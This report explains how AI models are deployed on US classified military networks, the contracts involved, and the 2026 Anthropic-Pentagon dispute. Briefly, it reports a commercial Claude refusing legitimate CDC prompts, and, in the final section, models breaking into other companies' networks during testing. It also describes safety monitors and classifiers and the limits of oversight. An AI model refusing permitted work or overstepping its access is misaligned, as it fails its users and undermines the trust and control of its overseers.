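# AI companies on classified military networks: how access is granted and who oversees the use

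## What classified networks are and how AI companies came to supply them

The United States government keeps classified information on computer networks separate from the public internet. Since 2024, some of these networks have run commercial large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Military and intelligence staff use the models to sort reports, search data and draft documents. The Maven Smart System, one program that includes them, combines military data and proposes targets.

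The companies that make these models also sell them to the public and publish rules on how customers may use them. In early 2026 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, refused to drop two of its rules for the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since 2025). President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Much of what the public knows about AI on classified networks comes from the lawsuits that followed.

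### Secrecy levels, networks and clearances

American officials classify information by the harm its release could do. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, a document is Secret if disclosure could cause "serious damage" to national security, and Top Secret if the damage could be "exceptionally grave". A lower level, Confidential, matters little here. Intelligence that could expose a source or a method is often also placed in a compartment, and only people admitted to that compartment may read it.

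Each level has its own network. Pentagon staff write ordinary email on NIPRNet, which connects to the internet through guarded gateways. Secret work happens on SIPRNet, and Top Secret intelligence work happens on JWICS. Users cannot reach the public internet from either of these classified networks, which staff call "the high side". Moving a file from one network to another requires a controlled procedure.

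The Pentagon has a parallel scale of "impact levels" for cloud services, and company announcements usually give these numbers instead of the names above. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, Level 5 is the highest for sensitive but unclassified information, Level 6 covers classified data and Level 7 covers Top Secret. To run at any of these levels, a product needs an authority to operate, which is an official's formal decision that it is secure enough.

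News reports often confuse classified and unclassified networks. GenAI.mil, the chatbot platform that the Pentagon opened to all its staff in December 2025, is a Level 5 system and holds nothing classified. Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that ChatGPT arrived there on 31 August 2026, after months of security testing, for unclassified work only. OpenAI had agreed months earlier to supply the classified networks. Claude, by contrast, had gone into classified work first.

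A person may read Secret or Top Secret material only if they hold a security clearance at that level and need the information for their job. The clearance follows a background investigation into such things as debts, criminal record and foreign ties. Companies need a facility clearance, which the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, a Pentagon body, grants after examining a firm's ownership, foreign influence and senior managers. Anthropic's vetting took 18 months and ended in a Top Secret clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts of one of the company's two lawsuits. Even at a cleared company, engineers who helped train a model have no right to see what a classified customer does with it unless they hold a clearance and need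 to know, and cleared colleagues may not share that information with those who don't meet both conditions.

### How a model runs, and what restrains it

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Anyone with the file and enough specialised chips can run, copy or retrain the model. Most leading developers therefore keep the weights to themselves and sell access through an interface (API). The customer's software sends requests over the internet to machines run by the developer or its cloud partner, which send back answers. The customer never receives the weights, and the developer can log or block requests, quickly replace the model with a new version, or close the account.

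Requests cannot leave a classified network, so a copy of the model has to be installed inside it, often on machines that a cloud or analytics company operates for the government. The user's software may still call an API, but servers inside the network handle the call, and the developer does not automatically see the requests or responses. In Anthropic's case, the government's four-page risk memorandum relied on the idea that the company would keep back-door access to Claude after delivery. The government's lawyers later backed away from this, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic has no such access.

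Some developers go further and publish their weights for anyone to download, which leaves the developers with no technical control over the models. The Pentagon also wants these open models. In May 2026, Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, described them as a new effort running alongside the closed models.

Developers that try to restrict how their models are used have two tools, a usage policy and a safety stack. A usage policy lists things the customer agrees not to do and is binding like any other contract term. A safety stack is a set of technical safeguards, made up of refusals trained into the model, filters that block requests or answers, and programs that flag suspicious activity.

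The ordinary commercial Claude has both. In 2025 the technical kind affected staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, when the commercial version refused some of their prompts. Anthropic and its partners then worked to give the agency the access it needed. Government lawyers raised the episode repeatedly in court, but Judge Lin saw nothing in the record to suggest that the agency thought the refusals were malicious or even negligent. The episode illustrates why agencies that have legitimate reasons to work on dangerous subjects want a less restricted product.

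Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, is less restricted. Its monitor gives prompts a risk score but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. The usage policy is also looser. By January 2026, the version for the Pentagon's suppliers allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Lin found that these two prohibitions, Anthropic's red lines, are "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing them and cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses the model.

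### The main parties

- The Pentagon is the customer. Secretary Pete Hegseth and Under Secretary Michael have spoken for it in the dispute.
- The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office is the Pentagon unit that exists to speed up the adoption of data tools and AI, and it signed the 2025 contracts.
- The intelligence agencies include the National Security Agency, which sits inside the Pentagon, and the Central Intelligence Agency, which does not.
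- Anthropic makes Claude. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, negotiated with Michael directly.
- OpenAI makes ChatGPT.
- Google makes Gemini and is also a cloud company.
- xAI makes Grok and is now part of SpaceX, the rocket company, under whose name it appears in the 2026 agreements.
- Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Oracle run cloud data centres for the government, including ones for classified work.
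- Palantir, a data-analysis firm, makes the Maven Smart System and brought Claude into the Pentagon's classified work.

### Chronology

- April 2017: The Pentagon set up Project Maven to bring AI into military intelligence, starting with drone footage.
- June 2018: Google said it would not renew its Maven contract, after protests by its employees.
- 2024: The Pentagon began using Claude "in connection with various military operations", in the words of a later appeals court order that appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).
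- 14 July 2025: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each won a Pentagon award with a ceiling of $200 million, which CDAO (2025) announced as a way to develop AI agents for national security work.
- 9 January 2026: Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum that ordered an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.
- 27 February 2026: Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and Hegseth announced a supply chain risk designation, a finding that lets agencies exclude a supplier as a danger to government systems.
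- The same weekend: OpenAI concluded a classified deal of its own, hours before the United States went to war with Iran.
- May 2026: The Pentagon announced agreements for its classified networks with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.
- 27 August 2026: Judge Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.
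- 25 September 2026: A federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one, as Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reported for the Associated Press.
- 5 October 2026: The BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products.
- 13 October 2026: Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the case summary in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

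The 2025 awards paid for prototypes. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) traces the tools now on the classified networks back to those prototype awards. It draws on more than 400 pages of contract paperwork that The Intercept, a news site, obtained through a lawsuit. Many of those pages are heavily redacted, and only one of the contracts, OpenAI's, reflects a classified deployment.

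Of the companies the Pentagon had signed up for GenAI.mil, Anthropic was for a time the only one that also had models in classified workflows. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon policy adviser, told DefenseScoop that Anthropic's early arrival "paved the way" for the others. Michael has since called the dependence on one supplier a mistake. He told reporters in September that any single model might fall behind its rivals and leave troops with the worse tool. That seems right, and it would have justified signing more companies even if Anthropic had agreed to everything the Pentagon wanted.

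It is harder to say how far the replacements have got. The May announcement covered Levels 6 and 7, but DefenseScoop could not establish which of the eight companies already had authorisation to run there, and Pentagon spokespeople did not answer its questions. According to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Michael said in September that the move off Anthropic was about 90 per cent complete, that all of the Maven work had moved "months ago", and that both ChatGPT and Grok were in use there. He also said that Maven's users liked the new ChatGPT "a lot better". Michael was describing his own programme, and nobody outside it has checked his statements. The Pentagon missed its original target of the end of August because Claude was in so many systems, according to BBC reporting relayed by 정 (2026) in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*.

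The August and September rulings can both stand because the government had designated Anthropic under two separate statutes, and each court reviewed only one. The September decision lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and bar it from defence work. Anthropic's request for a rehearing was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. So at the start of December 2026, the United States military had several suppliers of classified AI, but no longer Anthropic, which had been the first.

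### The question in dispute

The dispute began on the unclassified side in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told the company to remove every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its two red lines. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. According to an undisputed account in the court record, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's worries "understandable", but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security needs.

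Trump's order came about an hour before the deadline and Hegseth's announcement shortly after it, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026) reports that, according to an anonymous source, Michael was on the phone offering Anthropic a deal when Hegseth posted. The source said the deal would have required the company to allow the collection or analysis of Americans' location, browsing and financial data bought from data brokers.

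The two sides agreed on more than the posts suggested. Amodei wrote the day before the deadline that military decisions belong to the Pentagon and not to private companies, and the Pentagon asked only for uses that the law allows. They disagreed about whether a supplier may add its own limits to those set by law. Amodei argued for such limits because the people who wrote surveillance law did not anticipate what AI can do with data on Americans, and because Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons without people. The government answered that elected leaders and their appointees decide how the military fights, and that a company should not use its terms of service to make that decision.

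Anthropic and the Pentagon cannot easily check on each other, as the two sides could in most industries. Anthropic cannot see whether the Pentagon respects a red line. The Pentagon cannot read a model's weights well enough to know what its maker has trained into them, and the judges in the September majority thought the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it performing authorised tasks. The public sees even less. The dispute is over who may limit the use of a model that outsiders cannot watch: the military that runs it, the company that built it, that company's employees, an independent review body, or Congress.

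## How a model reaches a classified network

An analyst on a classified network rarely deals with the company that trained the model. The developer prepares a version for government customers, and a cloud company installs it in data centres accredited for Secret or Top Secret work. A government official then grants authority to operate. Often an analytics firm builds the model into its own product, and the cleared analyst types requests into that product. Each of these organisations gains some control over the model, and the developer can be left with very little.

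### The government version and its host

Anthropic introduced its version for these customers in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025). The company said the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information", understand intelligence documents better, and are stronger in the languages and cybersecurity data that agencies work with. A commercial chatbot may refuse to work with a document marked Secret because it looks like a leak, even when the user's job is to read such documents. Anthropic also said that agencies were already using Claude Gov and that it had gone through the same safety testing as the company's other models, but it gave no test results.

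In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI wrote that other laboratories had reduced or removed their guardrails for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. It promised not to supply "guardrails off" models itself. OpenAI was defending a deal it had just signed, but Judge Lin's finding that Anthropic's red lines are purely contractual supports part of its criticism.

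The model then needs a host, because the largest models run on racks of specialised chips and few companies operate those inside buildings accredited for secret data. The Pentagon buys commercial cloud capacity from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle under a shared contract, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability. Cloud companies set aside separate groups of data centres, called regions, for Secret and Top Secret customers.

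### Impact levels and authority to operate

On the Pentagon's scale for cloud services, Level 2 covers public and low-risk information, and Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information, such as personnel files. Level 6 covers information classified up to Secret, and Level 7 is only "a semi-official term", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Intelligence agencies follow separate rules, Intelligence Community Directive 503, under which officials at each agency decide whether to accept the risk of running a system.

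Approval for a Pentagon system usually takes two decisions. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the Pentagon's computing, checks a cloud service against the security requirements for a given level and grants a provisional authorisation. An official in the organisation that wants to use the service then reviews the system and signs its authority to operate. That official can rely on DISA's review of the buildings, servers and encryption, and examine only what the new system adds.

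Approvals carry over between agencies, a practice officials call reciprocity. FedRAMP, the government-wide programme for checking cloud services, produces evidence that DISA can reuse for Levels 4 and 5. Directive 503 encourages intelligence agencies to accept one another's assessments. Reciprocity favours companies that already hold approvals, because each one makes the next cheaper to get.

Microsoft's sale of OpenAI's models shows the sequence. Its government cloud already held the necessary approvals when it added Azure OpenAI. *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (Phillips, 2025) reports that the service gained FedRAMP's High approval and Levels 4 and 5 in September 2024. Approval for Top Secret work under Directive 503 followed in January 2025, and DISA added Level 6, which covers Secret work, in early February. Top Secret approval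 came before Secret because different authorities handled the two.

All these decisions concern security, including whether data could leak, who can log in and how quickly the operator patches a flaw. An authority to operate is not evidence that a model summarises intelligence accurately or proposes the right targets. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), a Democrat from Massachusetts, asked Hegseth in a July letter what internal testing the Pentagon does to compare the accuracy of different companies' models.

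### Through Palantir, through a cloud company, or by direct agreement

Claude entered classified work through Palantir's software. In November 2024, Anthropic and Palantir announced that government customers could use Claude 3 and 3.5 in Palantir's AI Platform, a product for building AI tools on top of an organisation's data. The models ran on Amazon's SageMaker service, in an environment supported by Amazon's cloud. Palantir held Level 6 accreditation for that environment, so Anthropic did not need an accredited data centre. Palantir called itself the first industry partner to bring Claude to classified environments.

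Claude was also available through Amazon's Top Secret cloud, according to Semafor's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*, but Mathews (2026) described Palantir in Fortune as the Pentagon's main channel to the model. Going through Palantir saved Anthropic a great deal of time, but it also put another company between Anthropic and the people using Claude. After the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began, Palantir had to deal with the consequences. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, told Fortune in March that "we are legitimately still in the middle of all this."

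Google needs no intermediary because it owns both the model and a cloud. It announced in *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization* that its isolated cloud, Google Distributed Cloud, had been approved for Secret and Top Secret intelligence work and for Top Secret Pentagon work. The cloud received Level 6 approval in May 2025. Palmer (2025) wrote in *Google Distributed Cloud (GDC) & GDC air-gapped appliance* that Gemini was by then available at both Level 6 and Top Secret, on a platform that Google itself manages. *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, which Google last reviewed in April 2026, lists Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash among the services DISA has authorised at Level 6.

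OpenAI's models first reached classified networks through the cloud of its partner, Microsoft. Agencies bought Azure OpenAI from Microsoft, which ran the model. In *Unlocking new possibilities* (2025), Microsoft told Top Secret customers that their prompts and the model's answers would stay inside its Top Secret cloud and were "not available to OpenAI", so a developer using this route does not see how its model is used.

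These announcements and the usual account, in which Claude was for a long time the only advanced model on the Pentagon's classified networks, can both be true, though they seem to conflict. A cloud company may list a model in its classified catalogue without any large military programme having adopted it. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported in February that the military was using ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in unclassified settings. By then, Microsoft had offered OpenAI's models to Top Secret customers for a year, and Google had offered Gemini for about nine months. The companies did not name the agencies that used these services, so it is safest to apply the claim about Claude only to the Pentagon's main operational systems, above all Maven.

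In February 2026 OpenAI made a direct agreement with the Pentagon. It said it had not sought a classified contract earlier because it did not think its safeguards were ready. Microsoft had meanwhile been selling OpenAI's models to classified customers. Under the new agreement OpenAI runs the safety stack itself, including classifiers (programs that check for forbidden uses), which it can update. Cleared OpenAI engineers work alongside the government, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. All of this comes from OpenAI, which has published only extracts of the contract.

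A developer with a direct Pentagon agreement still needs a host for its models. In March, Reuters' *OpenAI to sell AI to US agencies through Amazon cloud unit* (2026) reported that OpenAI would sell to defence and other agencies through Amazon for classified and unclassified work, partly to serve its Pentagon deal. The following month, OpenAI and Microsoft ended Microsoft's cloud exclusivity over OpenAI's models, although Microsoft remained the primary cloud partner, according to Washington Technology's *OpenAI announces availability across cloud providers* (2026). OpenAI's models can therefore reach classified users through two clouds, on different terms.

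In an update on 2 March, OpenAI said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. But Microsoft has sold Azure OpenAI in its Top Secret cloud to "the defense and intelligence communities" since January 2025, and OpenAI did not explain how the exclusion affects that product. Intelligence agencies outside the Pentagon, such as the Central Intelligence Agency, make their own arrangements.

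### Cloud, air-gapped and edge deployment

A cloud system can be air-gapped. Microsoft's Secret and Top Secret regions, which it calls "air-gapped clouds", are large shared data centres with no connection to the internet. An agency can also put an air-gapped system on its own premises. *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* (Shirodkar, 2025) describes a version of Google's cloud that scales from one server to hundreds of racks, with Gemini running on Nvidia chips that the customer can buy.

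Edge deployment puts the computing in the field, where a link to a data centre may be slow, jammed or missing. Google sells an appliance for this that fits in a rugged case and can "remain disconnected indefinitely". Palmer said its functions include speech recognition, translation and text recognition. These are smaller tasks than those a full Gemini model handles.

OpenAI's agreement allows only cloud deployment, and the company argues that this rules out fully autonomous weapons because they would need a model on board. The restriction is a real obstacle for a drone that has to keep working after it loses its link, but a much weaker one for software that helps choose targets, which can run in a data centre hundreds of miles from the weapon.

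### One request in the Maven Smart System

Suppose an analyst at a military headquarters in late 2025 wants to know which vehicles appear in more than one of the past week's reports on a port. She logs in to Maven on the Secret network and types the question. This example assumes Maven used the setup that Anthropic and Palantir had announced a year earlier.

When an analyst types a question, Palantir's software checks which data she may see and fetches the matching reports. It combines them with her question into a prompt, often much longer than what she typed, and sends it to the service running Claude in Palantir's environment on Amazon's cloud. Claude Gov's monitor gives the prompt a risk score, and the model writes an answer. Palantir's software then displays the answer in Maven, and the analyst decides whether to check it against the reports, pass it on or discard it.

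| Layer | Who holds the contract | Who runs it | Who keeps records | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network and military data | The Pentagon is the customer | The Pentagon | The Pentagon logs network access | The Pentagon, which can also withdraw authority to operate |
| Maven | Palantir, with the Pentagon | Palantir | Palantir's software logs users, questions and answers | Palantir, with the Pentagon's approval |
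| Servers and model service | Amazon, with Palantir | Amazon and Palantir | Both log technical activity | Amazon and Palantir, which can install or remove a version |
| Claude | Anthropic, with Palantir | Anthropic runs no servers here | Risk scores stay on the network, where Anthropic cannot read them | Anthropic trains new versions but cannot install them |

The entries on hosting come from the companies' announcement, and those on Anthropic's position come mostly from the court record. The entries on logs, other than the risk scores, are inferences from how such software normally works. Knowing how long Palantir and the Pentagon keep the logs and who may read them would be useful, because anyone investigating a misuse would have to start with the logs.

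The table leaves out Anthropic's July 2025 prototype award. This was an Other Transaction agreement, a flexible contract outside the main purchasing rules. Anthropic therefore had a direct relationship with the Pentagon as well as one through Palantir.

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) argues that a state using a supplier's model should control six things: what the outputs may inform, which model gets which task, which version runs, when the system refuses, what the logs record and who approves an action. The paper is conceptual and has no evidence from a working system. In the Maven example, the analyst and her commanders approve the action, Palantir's software directs the request, and Anthropic's training shapes the refusals.

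Wei and Shu also warn of "version drift", in which a supplier updates its model and the customer's results change without warning. A closed network gives some protection against this because the old version keeps running until someone brings in a new one. Anthropic told the court that the Pentagon can also test a model before deploying it, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The drawback is that the military uses older models. OpenAI's direct agreement provides less of this stability, because OpenAI can update its classifiers and so change what the system lets through.

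ChatGPT and Grok have replaced Claude in Maven, so the lower rows of the table would now name other companies. The Pentagon and Palantir would keep their rows. Phillips had named Palantir as an early user of OpenAI's models in Microsoft's Secret and Top Secret clouds, so Palantir already had at least one route to those models. Neither Palantir nor the Pentagon has said which cloud now carries Maven's requests to ChatGPT.

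### GenAI.mil is a separate system

Most people in the Pentagon who use a chatbot at work use GenAI.mil, which is separate from the route just described. It opened with only Gemini, and ChatGPT and Grok were both added on the same day in August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Staff use ChatGPT there for planning, logistics and administrative tasks such as filling in travel forms.

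The portal had almost 1.7 million users by July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). The Pentagon gave an earlier figure of 1.3 million in *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, its press release on the May deals, and said staff had sent tens of millions of prompts and deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agents. All of these figures cover only the unclassified portal, and the Pentagon gave no comparable figures for classified networks.

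Despite these numbers, not every user is impressed. One official told Vincent in September, on condition of anonymity, that the portal had no API and did not let the official build agents. The official estimated that work that took four hours on government systems could be done in 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. The remark about agents seems inconsistent with the Pentagon's count of them, though perhaps the official and the Pentagon meant different things by the word.

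The systems may not stay separate. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* reported in May that Andrew Mapes, then a senior official in the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, said the office wanted to extend GenAI.mil to Levels 6 and 7. If that happens, people will no longer be able to tell from the name alone whether a given use is classified.

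### How much faster approval has become

Reuters' *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic* (May 2026) reported that newer AI suppliers said the military was now bringing them onto Secret and Top Secret systems in less than three months. The process had previously taken 18 months or longer. Reuters did not name the companies, and the Pentagon's release gave no processing times.

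The two figures may measure different processes. Anthropic's 18 months of vetting led to a facility clearance, which applies to a company, whereas an authority to operate applies to a system. A new supplier that runs its model on Amazon's or Microsoft's accredited cloud also inherits years of earlier security work, so its approval would look fast even if officials had not changed the process.

Better evidence exists for updates to models already in use. Microsoft (2025) put GPT-5.2 on its commercial cloud on 11 December 2025. Five weeks later, on 15 January 2026, it announced the same model for its Secret and Top Secret clouds in *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure* (2026), and said it had sped up the release because of customer demand. However, Azure OpenAI had held its approvals for almost a year by then, and a newcomer would have more to do.

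Adding ChatGPT to GenAI.mil went more slowly, even though the platform is unclassified. In June, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026) reported the company's expected date, but ChatGPT arrived nearly two months late. Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon adviser, said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that software changes inside the department can be "excruciating" and that even installing Microsoft Office takes months. A new supplier could reach Top Secret networks in three months, particularly with Hegseth pushing for it, but so far the evidence for that timeline is what unnamed companies told a reporter.

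### What the May 2026 agreements gave each kind of company

The eight companies in the May announcement have different roles. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX make closed models. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle are included mainly as hosts, and Google is also a host. Nvidia makes the chips that most models run on and also publishes open models. Reflection, a start-up, intends to publish open models, but Warren pointed out in July that it had not yet released any.

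According to the War Department's release, all eight companies "will provide resources to deploy their capabilities" at Levels 6 and 7 for "lawful operational use". The release contains no prices, dates or contract language. Breaking Defense wrote that the companies' AI was now approved for these networks, but a Pentagon spokesperson told the outlet that some companies were already on contract and others were still finalising the details. An agreement to supply a network is also separate from authority to operate on it.

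The May contracts completed initial deals that OpenAI and SpaceX had made earlier in the year, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima. Google's agreement allows use for "any lawful government purpose", according to a report by The Information that Reuters cited in *Pentagon reaches agreements with leading AI companies*. In a report that the Miami Herald ran as *Pentagon makes deals with AI companies to expand classified work*, The New York Times judged the agreements with cloud companies less significant than those with OpenAI and Google, because cloud companies only host the models, while the agreements with model makers determine how the Pentagon uses them.

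For closed models, the agreement with the host is separate from the one with the developer. An agreement with Amazon, for example, provides data centres and chips, while one with OpenAI sets the conditions for using ChatGPT. Microsoft's classified clouds already let customers run open models as well. With those, the host may be the only company with a continuing role.

Anonymous sources briefed on the negotiations told the Times that at least some companies had obtained safeguards on drones and surveillance similar to those Anthropic wanted. The extracts OpenAI published in February and March fit their account. If they were right, the Pentagon's objection to Anthropic's terms was as much about wording and precedent as about the uses themselves. Warren asked Hegseth to send the full terms by 20 July. She wanted to know whether all eight companies had signed the same language, whether any had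 received an offer that Anthropic had not, and whether OpenAI's terms were still those of 28 February.

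## What the contracts say and what remains hidden

Warren had to ask for the terms because almost nobody outside the Pentagon and the companies had seen them. In March 2026, The Intercept (2026) noted that OpenAI was publicly defending its classified deal, but neither the company nor the government would release the contract, "the only proof that matters". The news site later obtained part of that contract through its lawsuit, along with paperwork from the other three companies that won awards in 2025. These documents show what kind of agreement the companies signed and much of what they promised to do, but very little about how anyone enforces the limits.

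### Other Transaction agreements

Federal agencies normally buy under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a rulebook with standard clauses on matters such as accounting, changes and termination. For research and prototypes, Congress allows the Pentagon to sign an Other Transaction agreement instead, which falls outside most of those rules. The Pentagon likes these agreements because they are quick to sign and attract commercial firms that would not rebuild their accounting systems, or give up rights in their technology, for one government customer. If a company was chosen through a competition and its prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can usually award it the follow-on production work without a new competition, so a prototype deal can be worth much more to the company than its price.

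CDAO issued the 2025 awards under its own purchasing authority and presented them as proof that defence buying "can move at the speed of emerging technology". OpenAI's award came a month before the others. DefenseScoop reported it in June 2025 as a $200 million prototype Other Transaction agreement. The Pentagon need not spend all of that, so the figure is a poor guide to how much work it has ordered. HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, lists the agreement's potential value as $1,999,999 and its end date as June 2027, perhaps because it counts only the money committed so far.

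A company that signs such an agreement lacks some default protections, which *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) describes. Jessica Tillipman teaches government procurement law at George Washington University. Suppose a developer learns that an agency has used its model for a kind of surveillance that their contract forbids. Under an ordinary contract, the Contract Disputes Act lets the developer file a claim with the government's contracting officer and, if the officer refuses, appeal to an administrative board or the Court of Federal Claims. The developer normally has to keep supplying the model in the meantime. If it wins, months or years later, it usually gets money.

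That Act does not cover Other Transaction agreements. The parties may copy its procedures into their deal but do not have to, and the developer has a right to dispute a use or to terminate only if it negotiated one. A developer in a strong bargaining position could in principle get better terms than the standard ones, such as a right to suspend service as soon as it finds a breach. One that badly wants the contract could end up with weaker terms than an ordinary supplier has. The Intercept's reports on the released pages do not say which dispute terms, if any, the four companies obtained.

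Even a good termination clause only lets a company withdraw the model altogether, after the forbidden use has already happened. In wartime, the company may not be able to withdraw it at all. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders depended so heavily on Claude that, if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready.

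The law on prototype agreements keeps one outside check. Agreements that provide for payments above $5 million must normally let the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examine the company's records, although there are exceptions and officials can waive the requirement. These audits mostly concern money and management. In a review of how agencies buy AI, GAO recommended that the Pentagon and three other agencies require officials to systematically collect lessons from their AI purchases. All four agreed, which suggests they had not been doing so.

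### When the developer contracts with an intermediary

A developer that sells to the Pentagon through Palantir or a cloud company is in an even weaker position, because a contract binds only the parties who sign it. Suppose a developer licenses its model to an analytics firm on condition that nobody uses it for mass surveillance, and the firm sells the Pentagon a product containing the model without repeating that condition. If the Pentagon uses the product for mass surveillance, it has not broken its contract with the firm. The developer can complain only to the firm, which it depends on to reach the Pentagon and which may earn much of its income there.

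If the intermediary does pass the condition on, the Pentagon owes the duty to follow it to the intermediary. Under ordinary federal contracts, a subcontractor generally cannot bring its own claim against the government and has to persuade the main contractor to bring one for it. An intermediary with a large defence business has little reason to bring a claim over another company's usage policy.

Anthropic dealt with the Pentagon both directly and through Palantir. Tillipman points out that in such cases the developer's direct agreement may not determine how the military uses the model in the field, because the commercial agreement with the intermediary may have different rights and remedies. Reading Anthropic's full Pentagon agreement would therefore not be enough to tell which terms governed Claude in Maven.

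A licence may determine whether the Pentagon can adapt an AI model, keep a copy when the deal ends or pass it to another contractor. In August 2025, the Pentagon issued guidance on the intellectual property rights it should seek in AI programmes. By the last quarter of that year, according to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, tensions were emerging between the Pentagon and AI developers over those rights and over who decides what a system may be used for.

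### What the 2025 agreements contain

The Intercept obtained its pages under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a group that helped with the lawsuit, has posted them on its website. The pages cover the four original agreements and some later amendments.

All four agreements contain an "information sharing" provision. The Pentagon may give the companies datasets for testing models on military tasks, briefings on its missions and the threats it faces, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies provide their best models, brief officials on how those models perform and where the technology is heading, and comment on the Pentagon's AI strategies. Biddle reports that Google also agreed to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI and to run seminars on "responsible AI". Engineers and policy staff from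 all four companies are to join military officials in tabletop exercises, in which participants discuss or act out their responses to a simulated crisis.

Much of this is sensible, because a company can't adapt a model to intelligence work without knowing something about that work, and officials who have never seen the next generation of models will plan badly for it. But the companies are also advising on a strategy that helps determine how much of their product the Pentagon buys.

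In 2025 OpenAI described the pilot more narrowly than the Pentagon did. OpenAI said it would show how AI could improve the Pentagon's "administrative operations", with examples such as health care for service members' families, purchasing data and cyber defence. In its notice of the same award, the Pentagon said the prototypes were for "both warfighting and enterprise" problems. OpenAI also said that every use had to comply with its usage policies. Hegseth's "any lawful use" memorandum came about seven months later.

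All four agreements list "autonomous systems", next to intelligence analysis and cybersecurity, as an area in which the parties will refine models. This phrase has attracted particular criticism. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, told Biddle that it casts doubt on the red lines that Anthropic and OpenAI later defended. The phrase is a fair reason to ask what the companies built, but it does not show that they broke their own rules, since "autonomous systems" can mean a supply vehicle or a software agent as well as a weapon. Anthropic says that fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance were never among the uses in its Pentagon contracts, and the released text does not contradict this.

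### Companies forecasting their own risks

The agreements also schedule "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which the companies predict what could go wrong with coming models. The reason given in the contracts is that AI developers have "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and a clear view of the next wave of technology, so they can help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise".

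Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, rejects this reasoning. She told Biddle that AI companies' forecasts have offered little evidence and tend to stress risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race or speculative threats to human existence. A warning about an arms race is also an argument for buying more AI. She added that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models broke into other companies' computer networks during testing, which made her doubt that these firms should help design guardrails. She favors independent assessment and calls it a "subversion of democratic processes" to let companies judge risks with "life-or-death consequences".

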